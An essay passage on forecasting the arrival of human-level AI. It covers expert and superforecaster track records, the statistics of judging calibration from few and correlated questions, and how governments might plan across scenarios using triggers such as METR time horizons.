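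In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were much more cautious, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027.

The panel's 60 percent forecast correctly treated a proof as more likely than not, but it doesn't show whether the experts had the timing right. Someone who expected a breakthrough in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2039 could have given the same answer. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60 percent over fifteen years means about 6 percent a year. On that view, there was less than a one-in-ten chance of a proof within a year and a half, which is when it came.

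Nor can one event show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent. Their forecasts can be compared by how likely each one made the actual outcome:

- If the event happens, the result favors the 90 percent forecaster by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.
- If it doesn't happen, the result favors the 50 percent forecaster by 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1.

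The outcome can therefore favor one of them by at most 5 to 1. A reader who trusted both equally beforehand would then be at most 83 percent confident that the favored forecaster had the better view. For the LEAP experts who gave 81 percent and 30 percent on the Millennium question, the proof favors the higher figure by only 2.7 to 1.

Some questions are informative only if the answer is a surprise. The experts gave a 9 percent chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' forecast by 0.99/0.91, or less than 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

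Testing calibration takes many events. Imagine a forecaster who regularly says "70 percent", and a critic who suspects that only half of those events happen. A standard test allows a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and requires an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. The number of questions it needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

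It takes about 150 resolved forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's predictions come true 70 percent or 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations was long enough to reveal gross overconfidence, but few people who forecast AI have published that many probabilities and seen them resolve.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. One better model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes, n questions are worth only

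n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 47 questions are worth fewer than five, and no number of further questions would bring the total above five.

The tournament's four AI outcomes all depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they come closer to one or two tests than to four. Multiplying their ratios, which would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. An error shared by the whole group can also look like many separate failures.

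### Two readings of the recent errors

These errors are still a reason to doubt confident predictions of a late date. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, chosen for their excellent records on other subjects, gave three of the four AI outcomes less than a 10 percent chance. The surveyed researchers expected a breakthrough in mathematics to take about thirty years, and it took less than two. Forecasters have repeatedly thought the fast trend was unlikely to continue. Someone who is almost certain that human-level AI won't arrive before 2050 is making a similar judgment over a longer period and should be less sure of it.

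How far to move a late date is much less clear. Take the survey median of 2060 for HLMI, published in 2022, and suppose AI improves twice as fast as the respondents expected. If everything still needed for HLMI speeds up equally, the remaining 38 years become 19, and the date moves to 2041. But suppose half of the 38 years was for abilities that no benchmark measures, such as learning a job over months or handling objects in an unfamiliar home, and these improve no faster than expected. The date then moves only to about 2050. Benchmark results alone can't show which calculation is closer to the truth.

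The same errors don't show that 2029, 2045 or any other particular year is right. If progress has been faster than expected, human-level AI will probably arrive sooner than expected too, but we still don't know how much more progress it requires. Forecasters have also been wrong about AI in both directions. The AI 2027 scenario and the company leaders predicted faster progress than occurred, while the newsletter readers were close on several benchmarks, so moving every date by the same number of years would make some forecasts worse.

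The errors are even weaker evidence about a singularity. None of these tests covered the interval after human-level AI, when machines would be doing the research. Even a forecaster who had correctly predicted every benchmark score since 2022 would not have been tested on whether that interval will last one year or thirty.

### Is refusing to give a date also a forecast?

A reasonable objection to distrusting long-range dates is that people can't avoid forecasting. A ministry that trains teachers for forty-year careers without considering AI is acting as if human-level AI will come late or change little. The AI 2027 team used this argument to defend its model. Tetlock and colleagues make a related argument on behalf of people who think long-range forecasting can be improved. Giving no weight at all to past forecasting records, they write, implies absolute certainty that some abrupt change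 has made those records useless.

Both arguments are right about probabilities, but neither requires naming a single year. Without claiming to know the year, a person can still say that human-level AI has, for example, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 60 percent chance by 2045 and a 15 percent chance of not arriving this century. People can check those forecasts against what happens.

Many decisions don't require a predicted year for human-level AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion in damage if human-level AI arrived within five years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 1/20, or 5 percent. A forecaster who says 10 percent and one who says 65 percent should therefore both buy it. Their disagreement would matter for an $8 billion safeguard with the same benefit, because its threshold is 40 percent.

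When a forecaster says that a rough date is better than none, skeptics can reasonably reply that a precise year can do harm if people mistake it for knowledge and make plans that depend on it. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect the singularity in 2045 would be badly off if it came in 2085 or not at all. A wide range of dates would have given that person a reason to keep saving.

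### Planning across scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to take this approach, using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for instead of choosing the best estimate and optimizing for it. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences. Similarly, an agency could write one plan for human-level AI within three years and another for slow progress over decades, and look for measures that help in both.

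Sarma and colleagues also recommend matching each policy to the evidence it needs. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline. Help for workers can follow measured changes in jobs and productivity. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, for example whether the systems give attackers an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity. They add that officials would find forecasts more useful if the forecasts showed how the expected course of AI would change under different policies.

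Governments would then need triggers, observable events that make them reassess their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would call the slower scenarios into question:

- AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of when AI might set off the trigger for software projects. Two working weeks are 80 hours, 4.7 doublings from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May 2026. AI would reach that length around the end of 2027 if the time horizon doubled every four months, or in early 2029 if it doubled every seven. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so a government should also watch whether companies hand such work over to AI.

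Outsiders would find it much harder to tell when AI had automated half of AI research, because the companies hold the data. METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track automation in a standard form that they could share if necessary, but expect individual companies to hesitate for competitive reasons. They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

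Triggers have another weakness if the singularity follows soon after human-level AI. A government that starts drafting its response when AI already does most of the research might have only months to finish it. Sarma and colleagues recognize that much of the preparation they describe could come too late if the company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right. Governments would therefore have to write the plans, pass any necessary laws and assign the staff before a trigger occurs.
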